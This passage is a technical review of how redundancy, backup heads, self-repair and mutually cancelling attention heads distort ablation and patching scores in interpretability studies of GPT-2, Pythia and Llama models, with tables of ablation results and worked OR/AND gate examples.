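| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
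| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing the five most induction-like heads never abolished copying, and in GPT-2 medium and large it barely affected the gain. Removing the whole community destroyed nearly all of it. (A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one.)

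The low figures for GPT-2 medium and large may be partly due to removing only five heads. Five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large, which could have many more induction heads beyond those five. That cannot be the whole explanation, because five heads are an even smaller share of Pythia-2.8B, and removing them eliminated 41% of its gain.

In GPT-2 small, the community's total effect does not measure how many spare induction heads it contains. Removing the main previous-token head, 4.11, destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing the 24 heads other than 4.11 and the five induction heads destroyed 13.5%, which is within the range of the random controls for that set. But removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, even with the five induction heads still in place. The most likely reason is that some of the 24 can supply the same information as head 4.11, as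 in the image model.

The five induction heads and the remaining 25 show the reverse pattern, with separate effects that add up to 134%, well above the 94.7% for the whole community. This fits two groups performing consecutive steps of one process, where breaking either step stops the copying. The community therefore contains heads that duplicate the same step as well as heads that perform different steps.

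The controls provide strong evidence in GPT-2 small and medium, where removing a typical random set of heads destroyed at most 3% of the gain. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets did nearly as much damage as removing the community, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. In GPT-2 large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, which suggests broad damage as well as a loss of copying.

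Pythia-2.8B is the hardest case to interpret. Its community takes up more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which leaves too few other heads for a separate same-layer control. Wang had to include 222 of the community's own heads in that control, and removing it destroyed 90.5% of the gain. The result can't show whether clustering put the community's boundary in the right place, and it suggests that removing about half of the community would do nearly as much damage as removing all of it. The same-size control, which removed 443 heads from outside the community, is more informative. It reduced the gain by only 2.9%, so the model can copy random tokens without most of its other heads. This rules out a large part of the network, but a circuit that could be anywhere in 43% of the heads is hardly localised, and that set is too large to target with an edit.

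### Heads that look like induction heads but matter less

The attention pattern that identifies an induction head does not show how much the model relies on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with equal compute. Some saw only natural text, while others also saw snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, which reward induction directly. These snippets became rarer over the course of training.

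The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers at the two smaller model sizes but did not reliably improve performance. On the simple tasks that Todd and colleagues used to study function vectors, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

Sabry and Belz then removed the most induction-like head in each layer and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads. The figures are relative changes in average score on those tasks.

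| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying snippets: induction heads removed | With copying snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, the model trained with copying snippets depended less on the heads that looked most like induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that early training on copying causes several heads to learn it, and that these heads remain as redundant pathways.

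They did not measure redundancy directly, and their head counts only weakly support it as an explanation. At 1 billion parameters, 12 of the selected heads had a positive induction score in the model trained on natural text, compared with six in the model trained on snippets. If having more copies made a model less dependent on each one, the snippet model should have had more. It may instead rely less on induction for these tasks. Removing progressively more induction heads would help distinguish the explanations, because performance should eventually collapse only if the model was relying on spare copies. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model also shows how noisy these scores are.

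### Whether the remaining heads respond

Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that induction heads and previous-token heads are not self-repaired. Even without self-repair, parallel copies can explain why removing one or a few heads often had so little effect in the experiments above, partly because of how researchers score the results.

Suppose four induction heads each add 5 to the logit of the right token, and the other 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary all have a logit of 0. The loss is then close to 0 with all four heads, 0.015 with three, 1.2 with two, 5.8 with one and 10.8 with none. Each removal lowers the logit by exactly 5, so no other component is compensating. Yet the first removal accounts for about 0.1% of the total increase in loss, and the last two for almost 90%. Accuracy would drop even more sharply, because the right token has the highest logit until the last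 head is removed.

Wang treats it as a sign of redundancy when removing components together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone, and lists backup heads and self-repair among the known forms of redundancy. In this example, the excess damage comes entirely from the scoring. The same scoring can also make real damage look trivial. Removing the five induction heads from GPT-2 medium destroyed only 4.7% of the gain, but the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.20 to 0.62, which means the typical probability of the right token fell from about 82% to 54%.

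Only the image model's results are conclusive, because its heads cannot respond to one another. In GPT-2 small, the five strongest induction heads are in layers 5, 6 and 7, so the later ones receive the earlier ones' output and could change their behavior when it is removed. Some self-repair also seems likely in GPT-2 small for two other reasons. First, an induction head always predicts a token that occurred earlier in the text, which copy suppression requires, so removing the head should leave suppressors such as head 10.7 with less to suppress. Second, the final rescaling applies to induction heads as it does to all others. Rushing and Nanda may still be right that no dormant head takes over the copying.

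Their formula would not detect repair of previous-token heads in any case, because these heads have almost no direct effect on the answer. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct route from all the first-layer heads to the image model's output, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points. Freezing avoids this problem. Gong and colleagues used it after removing heads that included induction heads, and found a weak correlation. This is consistent with some response but does not show that the response is large.

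## Redundancy and opposition among heads that carry the task

Copying solves only some in-context tasks. If a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing and then ends with Egypt, the answer, Cairo, is nowhere in the prompt, so an induction head has nothing to copy. Such tasks are called abstractive. The main candidates for solving them are function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task that the examples show. Models often keep part of the ability after losing many of these heads, and some heads that respond to the examples make the right answer less likely.

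### Comparing function-vector heads with induction heads

Todd and colleagues computed a head's function-vector score by putting its average output from correct prompts into a prompt with shuffled example answers and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. The test can detect a head even when other heads do the same job, because it restores one head's output in a prompt that no longer shows the task. A head that lowers the probability of the right answer should get a negative score and rank near the bottom.

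Yin and Steinhardt used this score to find out which heads few-shot performance depends on. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt. In each of 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they mean-ablated 1% to 20% of the heads, starting with those that had the highest function-vector scores or the strongest induction attention.

Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, which did more than removing random heads. The gap between function-vector and induction heads shrank as more heads were removed, probably because function-vector heads also tend to rank high for induction. Removing the top 10% or 20% of induction heads therefore removes many function-vector heads too.

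Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment to separate the effects of the two kinds of head. When removing induction heads, they kept any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads (about 20 heads in their largest models), and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

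Yin and Steinhardt describe the size of these effects in text and plots, without a table of numbers. The accuracy axis for Pythia-6.9B is marked from 0.2 to 0.5, so the model kept some accuracy even after the largest removal.

The exclusions also limit the conclusion, because they leave intact the heads that rank high on both measures. The experiment shows that heads specialised for induction matter little on these tasks, but the induction behaviour of the mixed heads may still be useful.

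The result also depends on what counts as in-context learning. The looser measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

### An earlier result that points the other way

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama-3-8B on the same kind of string-labelling task as Doan and colleagues, also with ten examples. Mean-ablating the 1% of heads with the strongest induction attention lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7% (chance is 50%). Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%.

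Yin and Steinhardt suspect that such results arise because some of the removed induction heads are also function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova partly address this with another experiment, in which they kept the heads and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the loss comes from blocking that attention.

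But this is not conclusive. In a few-shot prompt, the same separator usually comes before every answer, including the one the model must predict. The tokens after earlier separators are therefore the example answers, which a function-vector head probably needs to read as well. The tasks also differ, since spotting a repeated letter is closer to what induction heads do than naming a capital city is. Each finding could therefore be right about its own task.

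Crosbie and Shutova's results also suggest redundancy. When the pattern was a fruit followed by an animal, removing 1% of the heads lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 96.2%, and removing 3% lowered it to 69.4%. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who removed up to 70% of the attention heads from OPT-66B with little loss on a range of tasks.

### What the surviving accuracy could come from

A model that still answers some questions without its top function-vector heads may be using weaker heads of the same kind, or the mixed heads excluded from the ablation. It may also be copying an answer that appears among the examples, or guessing from a short list of labels. Only the use of other task-carrying heads would count as redundancy here. Yin and Steinhardt did not freeze later components after an ablation, so their results also cannot distinguish parallel redundancy from self-repair.

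Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how far abstractive tasks depend on copying. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. This model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences, but its average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed in it, and removing them still hurt its performance.

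Some of the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy came from copying. When Şahin and colleagues removed all examples that shared the query's answer, its average accuracy fell to 15.1%, while that of the model trained to copy less rose to 22.1%. This comparison exaggerates the difference on tasks with few labels. In sentiment classification, for instance, removing the right label leaves only examples with the wrong one, and the ordinary model's accuracy dropped from 64.6% to 2.7%. Converting verbs to the past tense is a fairer test because answers do not repeat. The ordinary model scored 55.3% on it, and the other model 78.2%.

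Some in-context tasks seem to have little redundancy. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports an experiment with off-by-one addition, in which every example gives a sum that is one too high. With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one sum 86% of the time. With six heads ablated, it gave the ordinary sum every time. The remaining heads may still have supplied part of the "add one" signal, but not enough to change any answer.

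### Models that copy or reuse their layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the comparison, with the same exclusions, in ordinary, grown and looped models of three sizes. At the largest size, the ordinary model has 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The grown model began with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly copying a block of four, and the copies then trained independently. The looped model runs one block of eight layers twice, so it performs 36 layers of computation with 28 distinct layers.

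In all three of these largest models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. When more heads were removed, the loss of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary model. The relative importance of the two kinds of head therefore depends partly on how a model gets its depth, though Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

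The grown model also shows one way redundant heads can arise. Ten of its twelve most induction-like heads descend from two heads in the original four layers, and six of its twelve strongest function-vector heads descend from another two. In the looped model, a single head's weights act twice in every run. Kapl and colleagues ablated each use separately, but changing the weights would affect both uses.

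### Writers and cancellers

A head can attend strongly to the examples and still lower the correct token's score. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads with the strongest induction attention in each of their models. Six of the ten lowered that score in the model trained to copy less, compared with two in the ordinary model.

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied such opposition in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has four examples, each with two numbers from 0 to 7 and a label, A or B. After the examples come two numbers for the model to label. If the hidden rule is "A when the sum is above 7", the model should answer A for 6 and 3. In the hierarchical task, the rule compares the numbers with each other or with a threshold. In the modular task, it depends on whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3,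 5 or 7.

The measure, which Wang calls the readout, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. This equals the logit difference between them. Wang first picked 20 to 30 candidate heads in each model and task. These were the heads with the largest direct contributions to the readout, in either direction, together with any others whose direct contribution reliably depended on the example labels. Wang then built pairs of prompts with the same final numbers but different rules, and measured how far each head's direct contribution moved the readout from its value under one rule towards its value under the other:

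head's share = (readout with the head's direct contribution changed − readout before) / (readout under the other rule − readout before).

Suppose changing the rule moves the readout from −1 to +1. If changing one head's direct contribution moves it from −1 to −0.8, the head's share is 0.1. If the readout moves to −1.2 instead, the share is −0.1. Wang calls heads with a reliable share of at least 0.05 writers, and those at −0.05 or below cancellers. The six combinations of model and task had 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles in total, with some heads counted once for each task.

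Wang fixed these roles before testing them on 500 new prompts per combination. The table shows how much zero ablation changed the readout, in natural-log units.

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, cancellers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
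| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised the readout in every case and improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia-410M (top row), eight of the 14 heads support the right answer in the hierarchical task and six oppose it by about as much. Someone who removed all 14 together would find no average change in the readout and might wrongly conclude that they play no part in the task.

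The exact zero is partly luck. Removing both groups lowered the readout by 0.05 to 0.07 on five other samples of prompts, and by 0.17 on the original sample with mean ablation. These changes are still smaller than the effect of removing either group alone.

This kind of masking does not require self-repair, because the two groups already offset each other in the intact model. The cancellers also seem to differ from the suppressors on the name task, which respond to what the name movers write. If cancellers responded to writers in the same way, removing them should have less effect once the writers were gone. In Pythia-410M on the hierarchical task, removing the cancellers raised the readout by 0.25 without the writers and 0.29 with them. Across all six combinations, the effect was smaller without the writers in three and larger in three. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty,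 but they give no sign that cancellers mainly respond to writers.

### Whether cancellers make the model worse

Wang takes the gains in accuracy as evidence that cancellers reduce performance. However, the intact models are barely more accurate than a coin toss, and the labels may not be equally common. If every pair of numbers and every rule is equally likely, and A always means that the rule holds, always answering B would be right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one. Both figures exceed the accuracy of every intact model. An ablation could therefore raise accuracy just by making the model answer B more often.

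Some of Wang's other results fit this explanation. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages lowered the readout on the modular task but raised accuracy in all three models. Replacing both groups' outputs raised accuracy further, to between 64% and 67%.

A bias towards one label is unlikely to fully explain the cancellers, because most of them respond to the content of the prompt. Cancellers attend less than writers to the example labels and more to the commas and spaces between items. But for 20 of the 27 canceller roles, the examples and the final numbers account for most of the head's contribution. Wang also took the strongest canceller in each combination and shuffled the information it read from different positions while keeping its attention weights fixed. This removed between 52% and 83% of its negative contribution.

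### The same heads on another task

The two groups kept their opposing effects when Wang swapped the hierarchical and modular tasks, which share a format. Results were less consistent when Wang removed the groups found in Pythia-410M while the model produced antonyms or capital cities. Removing either group of cancellers raised the right capital's logit, by 0.14 and 0.23. On antonyms, removing the cancellers from the hierarchical task lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so these heads together support the right answer on antonyms even though they oppose it on the hierarchical task.

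Removing the three cancellers from the modular task had almost no effect on antonyms (+0.03). These three are also among the six hierarchical cancellers, so the support for antonyms must come mainly from the other three or from interactions among the six. Removing only head 11.4, the strongest canceller on both number tasks, caused a drop of 0.07 on antonyms, so it supports them only slightly by itself.

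The figure of 1.56 is a change in one logit, not a difference between two, so it may not show that the six heads favour the right antonym over other words. Zero-ablating them can also change the final rescaling or lower many logits at once. Even so, an editor who deleted the cancellers to improve the number task could damage other abilities.

Wang's heads may also differ from the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed. Wang chose candidates by their direct contributions, including negative ones, whereas the standard score for function-vector heads favours those that restore the right answer. Nobody has checked how much the two sets of heads overlap in the same models and tasks.

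### Removing successive layers from Llama-3-8B

*Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, an informal experiment from 2024, looked for redundancy across layers. The prompt listed pairs of numbers, such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), in which the second is twice the first plus three. The experimenter ran Llama-3-8B once with these examples and once without them, then patched the residual stream from the first run into the second at different depths. The earliest depth at which patching made the second run perform something like the task indicates where the first run had assembled the task.

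In the intact model, patching worked only from layer 12 onward. The experimenter then ablated every attention head in layers 10 and 11 during the run with examples. The model's answer hardly changed, but heads in layer 13 became much more active, and patching now worked only from layer 14 onward. When the experimenter also ablated layer 13, heads in layer 15 became more active, and patching worked only from layer 16 onward.

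After the experimenter also ablated layer 15, the model still gave the right answer in the run with examples, even though it had now lost all the heads in four of its 32 layers, or 128 of 1,024. But patching no longer transferred the task at any depth. Instead, it carried over almost the exact answer from the first run, perhaps because the model now worked out the answer before any single point in the stream held a reusable description of the task.

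The changes in layers 13 and 15 look like backup heads taking over, but the experiment cannot establish this. Those layers may have contributed to the task all along, in which case the total would take longer to become large enough to transfer once earlier contributions were removed. Freezing layer 13 at its normal output after ablating layers 10 and 11 would help distinguish these explanations. The post also gives no accuracy figures or comparison with removing other layers. It tests one rule in one model and shows that a task can survive the loss of the layers that first seem to carry it, but not how often this happens or which heads are responsible.

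## How compensation hides or inflates a component's importance

When attention heads share a job or respond to each other, a head's importance depends on which other heads are working at the time, so two sound experiments can give very different scores for the same head. Researchers often look for a circuit by removing heads one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the answer. This method assumes that each head has an importance of its own, which one experiment can measure.

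### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose heads A and B both supply the answer and either one is enough. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement as a tiny model in which each head writes 1 and the next step caps the sum at 1. They call it an OR gate. By changing the last step, they also built an AND gate, which needs both heads, and an ADDER gate, which adds the two contributions (1 from A and 1.5 from B). The table gives the output of each.

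| Working heads | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR gate, removing A alone leaves the output at 1, so A scores zero for importance. B scores zero for the same reason, although removing both would change the output to 0.

An experimenter might instead remove the heads one at a time, leaving out any head whose removal doesn't change the output. Removing A changes nothing, so A stays out. Removing B then takes the output from 1 to 0, so B looks essential. If the experimenter starts with B, A looks essential.

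One can also start with both heads broken and restore only one. Restoring A raises the output from 0 to 1, and so does restoring B. Each head now gets full credit, and the credits add up to 2, twice what the pair produces.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit within a team, averages a head's effect over every order of removal. If either A or B is enough, removing A lowers performance by 0 when A goes first and by 1 when it goes second, so A gets ½, as does B. The credits now add up correctly, but they no longer show whether either head is enough or both are needed. If both are needed (an AND gate), removing A lowers performance by 1 when it goes first and by 0 when it goes second, which also averages ½. Each head's share also shrinks as spare heads are added, so if any one of ten heads is enough, each gets 0.1.

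| Score of head A | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Restored alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Only in the ADDER gate do all three methods agree.

### What noising and denoising find

Patching a corrupted activation into an ordinary run is called noising, and the reverse is called denoising. Chen and colleagues work out what each finds when a method searches a whole network for the connections that matter:

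- Noising finds every connection in AND and ADDER gates, but at most one in each OR gate.
- Denoising finds every connection in OR and ADDER gates, but at most one in each AND gate.

A search may find one connection or none, depending on its method. ACDC, a widely used automatic method, tests connections in turn and permanently removes those that make little difference, so under noising it keeps whichever OR connection it tests last. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep, and its choice depends on the starting values. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others are intact, so it finds neither. Chen and colleagues observed all three results on the tiny model.

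Most automatic methods use noising, so they tend to miss spare connections. The usual check on a finished circuit does not catch this, because it runs the circuit by itself and compares its output with the full model's, and a circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to pass. Researchers also prefer small circuits, so a method that drops the spares scores better. The omission becomes apparent only when someone removes the circuit from the model and the model still gives the same answer.

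It is less clear how common each gate is in real models. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small on three tasks, including the name task. They classified a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. With ACDC, the three types were about equally common. Edge attribution patching and EdgePruning gave far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also gave few AND connections. Chen and colleagues chart these shares without giving percentages. The differences between methods suggest that the shares depend at least as much on the search method as on the model.

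Part of the even split between AND and OR connections may also come from the method. Chen and colleagues kept the noising and denoising circuits at about the same size, and two sets of the same size always have the same number of members outside their overlap. AND and OR connections would then be about equally common whatever the model contained.

The gates do seem to reflect real structure in the model, though. In the ACDC circuit for the name task, the connections in an OR gate nearly all come from one class of head. For example, several induction heads feed the same S-inhibition head. The connections in an AND gate mostly come from different classes, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head that feed the same induction head. The classification did not use these head classes, so the match is independent support for it.

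### Primary heads that look weak

Noising and denoising can give very different estimates of a single head's effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name task, using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. Restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting the same head in an ordinary run (noising) lowered it by only 0.294, ranking the head twelfth.

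They show that the two results always differ by an interaction term:

effect under noising = effect under denoising + interaction,

interaction = (both working) − (only A) − (only B) + (neither).

The OR gate has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so A gets full credit under denoising and none under noising. The interaction is +1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. In a real model, A is the head under test and B is everything that carries information bypassing the head. For head 9.9 the interaction is −2.281, so the head adds far less when the rest of the model is in its ordinary state.

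Denoising can also miss important heads, so 2.575 is not necessarily the head's true importance. The circuit contains nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which help to detect that a name occurs twice. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 heads (the size of the published circuit), but denoising ranked only one of them there. These heads fit the AND pattern. Restoring one of them has little effect because no name repeats in the corrupted prompts, so the other components that detect and use a repetition have none to process.

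The right score depends on the question. Gong and colleagues measured a drop of 0.28 after removing all three name movers. That figure correctly describes the ablation's effect on the answer, but it badly understates how much these heads contribute to the answer when nothing is ablated.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects the size of the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the corruption changes the head's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the head, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two states. If the later computation is linear between them, the interaction is zero.

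Noising and denoising should therefore agree more when the corrupted prompt is similar to the original. When it only swapped the two names, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. But similar prompts can also hide important heads, because swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated. All four induction heads in the circuit then drop out of the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated.

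A search method can also pass its tests and still fail on a language model because of interactions. Researchers often test these methods on small transformers that they compile from a program, so they know the right circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers and found essentially no interaction in 99.

### Backups that look irrelevant

A primary head that looks weak still leaves a trace, such as a large direct contribution. A perfectly dormant backup may leave none. Gong and colleagues prove this with their toy model, which can be written as

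output = q + (1 − q) · b.

Here q is 1 while the primary path works and 0 after its removal, and b is 1 while the backup works. The four combinations match the OR column in the table, with A as the primary and B as the backup. While q is 1, the term containing b vanishes, so neither changing the backup slightly nor removing it affects the output.

Suppose another head, N, has no connection to the answer. In the intact model, B and N can have the same activation, the same zero gradient and the same zero effect when ablated. Any score that uses only these three measurements must rate them equally, however many prompts the experimenter runs. Once A is ablated, removing B eliminates the answer entirely, while removing N still has no effect.

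The proof does not cover every kind of evidence. A head's weights and attention pattern can reveal that it is a backup, and Gong and colleagues used them to find two likely backups without removing anything. Real backups are also not perfectly dormant. Even so, the ordinary scores do poorly at identifying the eight known backups in GPT-2 small. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, a known backup ranked above another head with probability 0.60, where chance is 0.5, and none of the eight was in the top 20. The best of three gradient-based scores raised that probability to 0.67.

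The toy model shows self-repair, whereas the capped sum of Chen and colleagues shows parallel redundancy, because both of its heads always write 1. The two produce the same four outputs, so no combination of removals can distinguish them by the final output alone.

### Contributions that a suppressor cancels

A large direct effect can also overstate a component's importance. If a suppressor removes 70% of what A adds, as in the earlier example of erasure, ablating A gives a fair estimate of its net contribution, but its direct effect is more than three times as large.

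A gap between a head's direct and total effects does not show which effect to trust. If a backup caused the gap, the head was supplying the answer and the ablation hides its contribution. If a suppressor caused it, other parts of the model were already cancelling much of the head's contribution before the ablation. Both happen on the name task, so researchers need to know which later components changed as well as how much of the loss they made up. The cancellers in the number-labelling tasks are a separate problem because they offset other heads without responding to them.

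### Components that change after damage

Once A is removed from the OR gate, removing B eliminates the answer entirely. This correctly measures B's effect in the damaged model, but greatly overstates how much B matters in ordinary use. A search that removes heads one after another routinely takes such measurements, because it tests each later head after removing some of the earlier ones.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recorded several changes of this kind. Corrupting backup head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after they ablated the name movers. Backup head 11.2 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Suppressor 10.7 changed even more, from hurting the answer by 1.25 to helping it by 0.27.

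The effects of three other documented backups, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, were about the same with and without the name movers. This is expected for 9.0, which cannot read the name movers' output. All three still have a negative interaction with the rest of the model. This measure combines a head's relations with everything else, so it cannot identify which heads replace which, even though the negative values might suggest that these three are spare name movers.

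Large groups of heads can also switch from helping to hurting. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but without it they push the model towards the wrong name by 1.08. Someone who tested them only after removing the circuit would conclude that they are harmful.

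### Scores that use gradients

Removing heads one at a time is slow in a large model, so many methods estimate importance from gradients, which measure how the output or the loss responds to tiny changes. In the OR gate, the cap keeps the output constant when both heads work, so a tiny change to either head has no effect. A score that multiplies the gradient by the change in the head's output is therefore zero for both heads.

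Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found the opposite error with a different gradient score, the size of the loss gradient for a component's value and output weights. Ye trained small transformers, each with 16 heads and four MLPs, to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and tested them on lists longer than those in training. On reversal, the score's rank correlation with the accuracy lost when Ye ablated each component averaged 0.72. On sorting, the average was 0.27, and in one of the ten models the correlation was −0.18.

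Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant when Ye ablated them one at a time. In the sorting models, ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, and attributes the large gradients to redundancy.

That ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss from a single component, not with the sum of the separate losses. The group contained about 3.5 heads per model. If Ye removed all of them together, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that. Joint losses also varied widely, from 10 to 73 points. The excess is still large enough to suggest redundancy, but Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right, and such strict scoring can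 make accumulated damage look sudden.

Redundancy only partly explains the misleading scores. Gradients were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so a component's position affects its score whatever its role. The two kinds of score also measure different things. A weight gradient reflects how much the loss could change if the head wrote something else, including something harmful, so a spare head can score highly even though removing it does the model little harm.

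### Different circuits for the same mechanism

If removal order determines whether A or B survives, two searches of the same model can return different circuits. A researcher who compares circuits for two kinds of input might then take the difference as evidence that the model handles the inputs differently.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference on a copying task. Each prompt has five random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, after which the model must produce the target. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixed control set. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

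The circuits differed by band, by a small but statistically reliable amount. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Circuits from the same band also differed greatly from one another, with only 21 to 27% of connections appearing in all three. Yet these circuits did about equally well on each other's test prompts.

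Connections that appeared for only one band were not specialised for it either. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. When they swapped internal activations between bands, the output of every model except the smallest followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a band.

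The OR gate explains why keeping only what all the circuits share cannot recover the mechanism. If one search keeps A and another keeps B, their overlap contains neither. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the connections common to all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Connections present in at least three of the five recovered nearly all of that accuracy, as they did in every other model except the smallest. The common connections mostly belong to a familiar mechanism and often involve previous-token and induction heads.

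A lenient test can hide how much of a circuit is missing. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This method raised the accuracy of the same incomplete core in the largest model by 85 percentage points.

Different circuits can still reflect different mechanisms. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests found differences in both structure and function. The tests could have missed very small effects on the copying task, or specialisation at particular token positions.

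Equal performance also does not prove that circuits A and B use the same mechanism. The evidence for a single mechanism in the Pythia models includes the swapped activations and the familiar heads as well as the matching accuracy. This evidence is strong for copying random tokens, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, but neither task involves the function-vector heads used in more abstract tasks.

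### When the errors change which heads count

Rushing and Nanda argue that these errors often do little harm to circuit discovery. A researcher looking for a circuit needs to know whether a head belongs in it, not the exact size of its effect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is usually incomplete. If one head has 100 times the effect of a typical head and later components compensate for 70% of that effect when the head is removed, it still appears 30 times as important as a typical head.

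The result for head 9.9 partly supports this. Its score is 89% lower under noising than under denoising, but it still ranks twelfth and would easily be included in a circuit of 26 heads.

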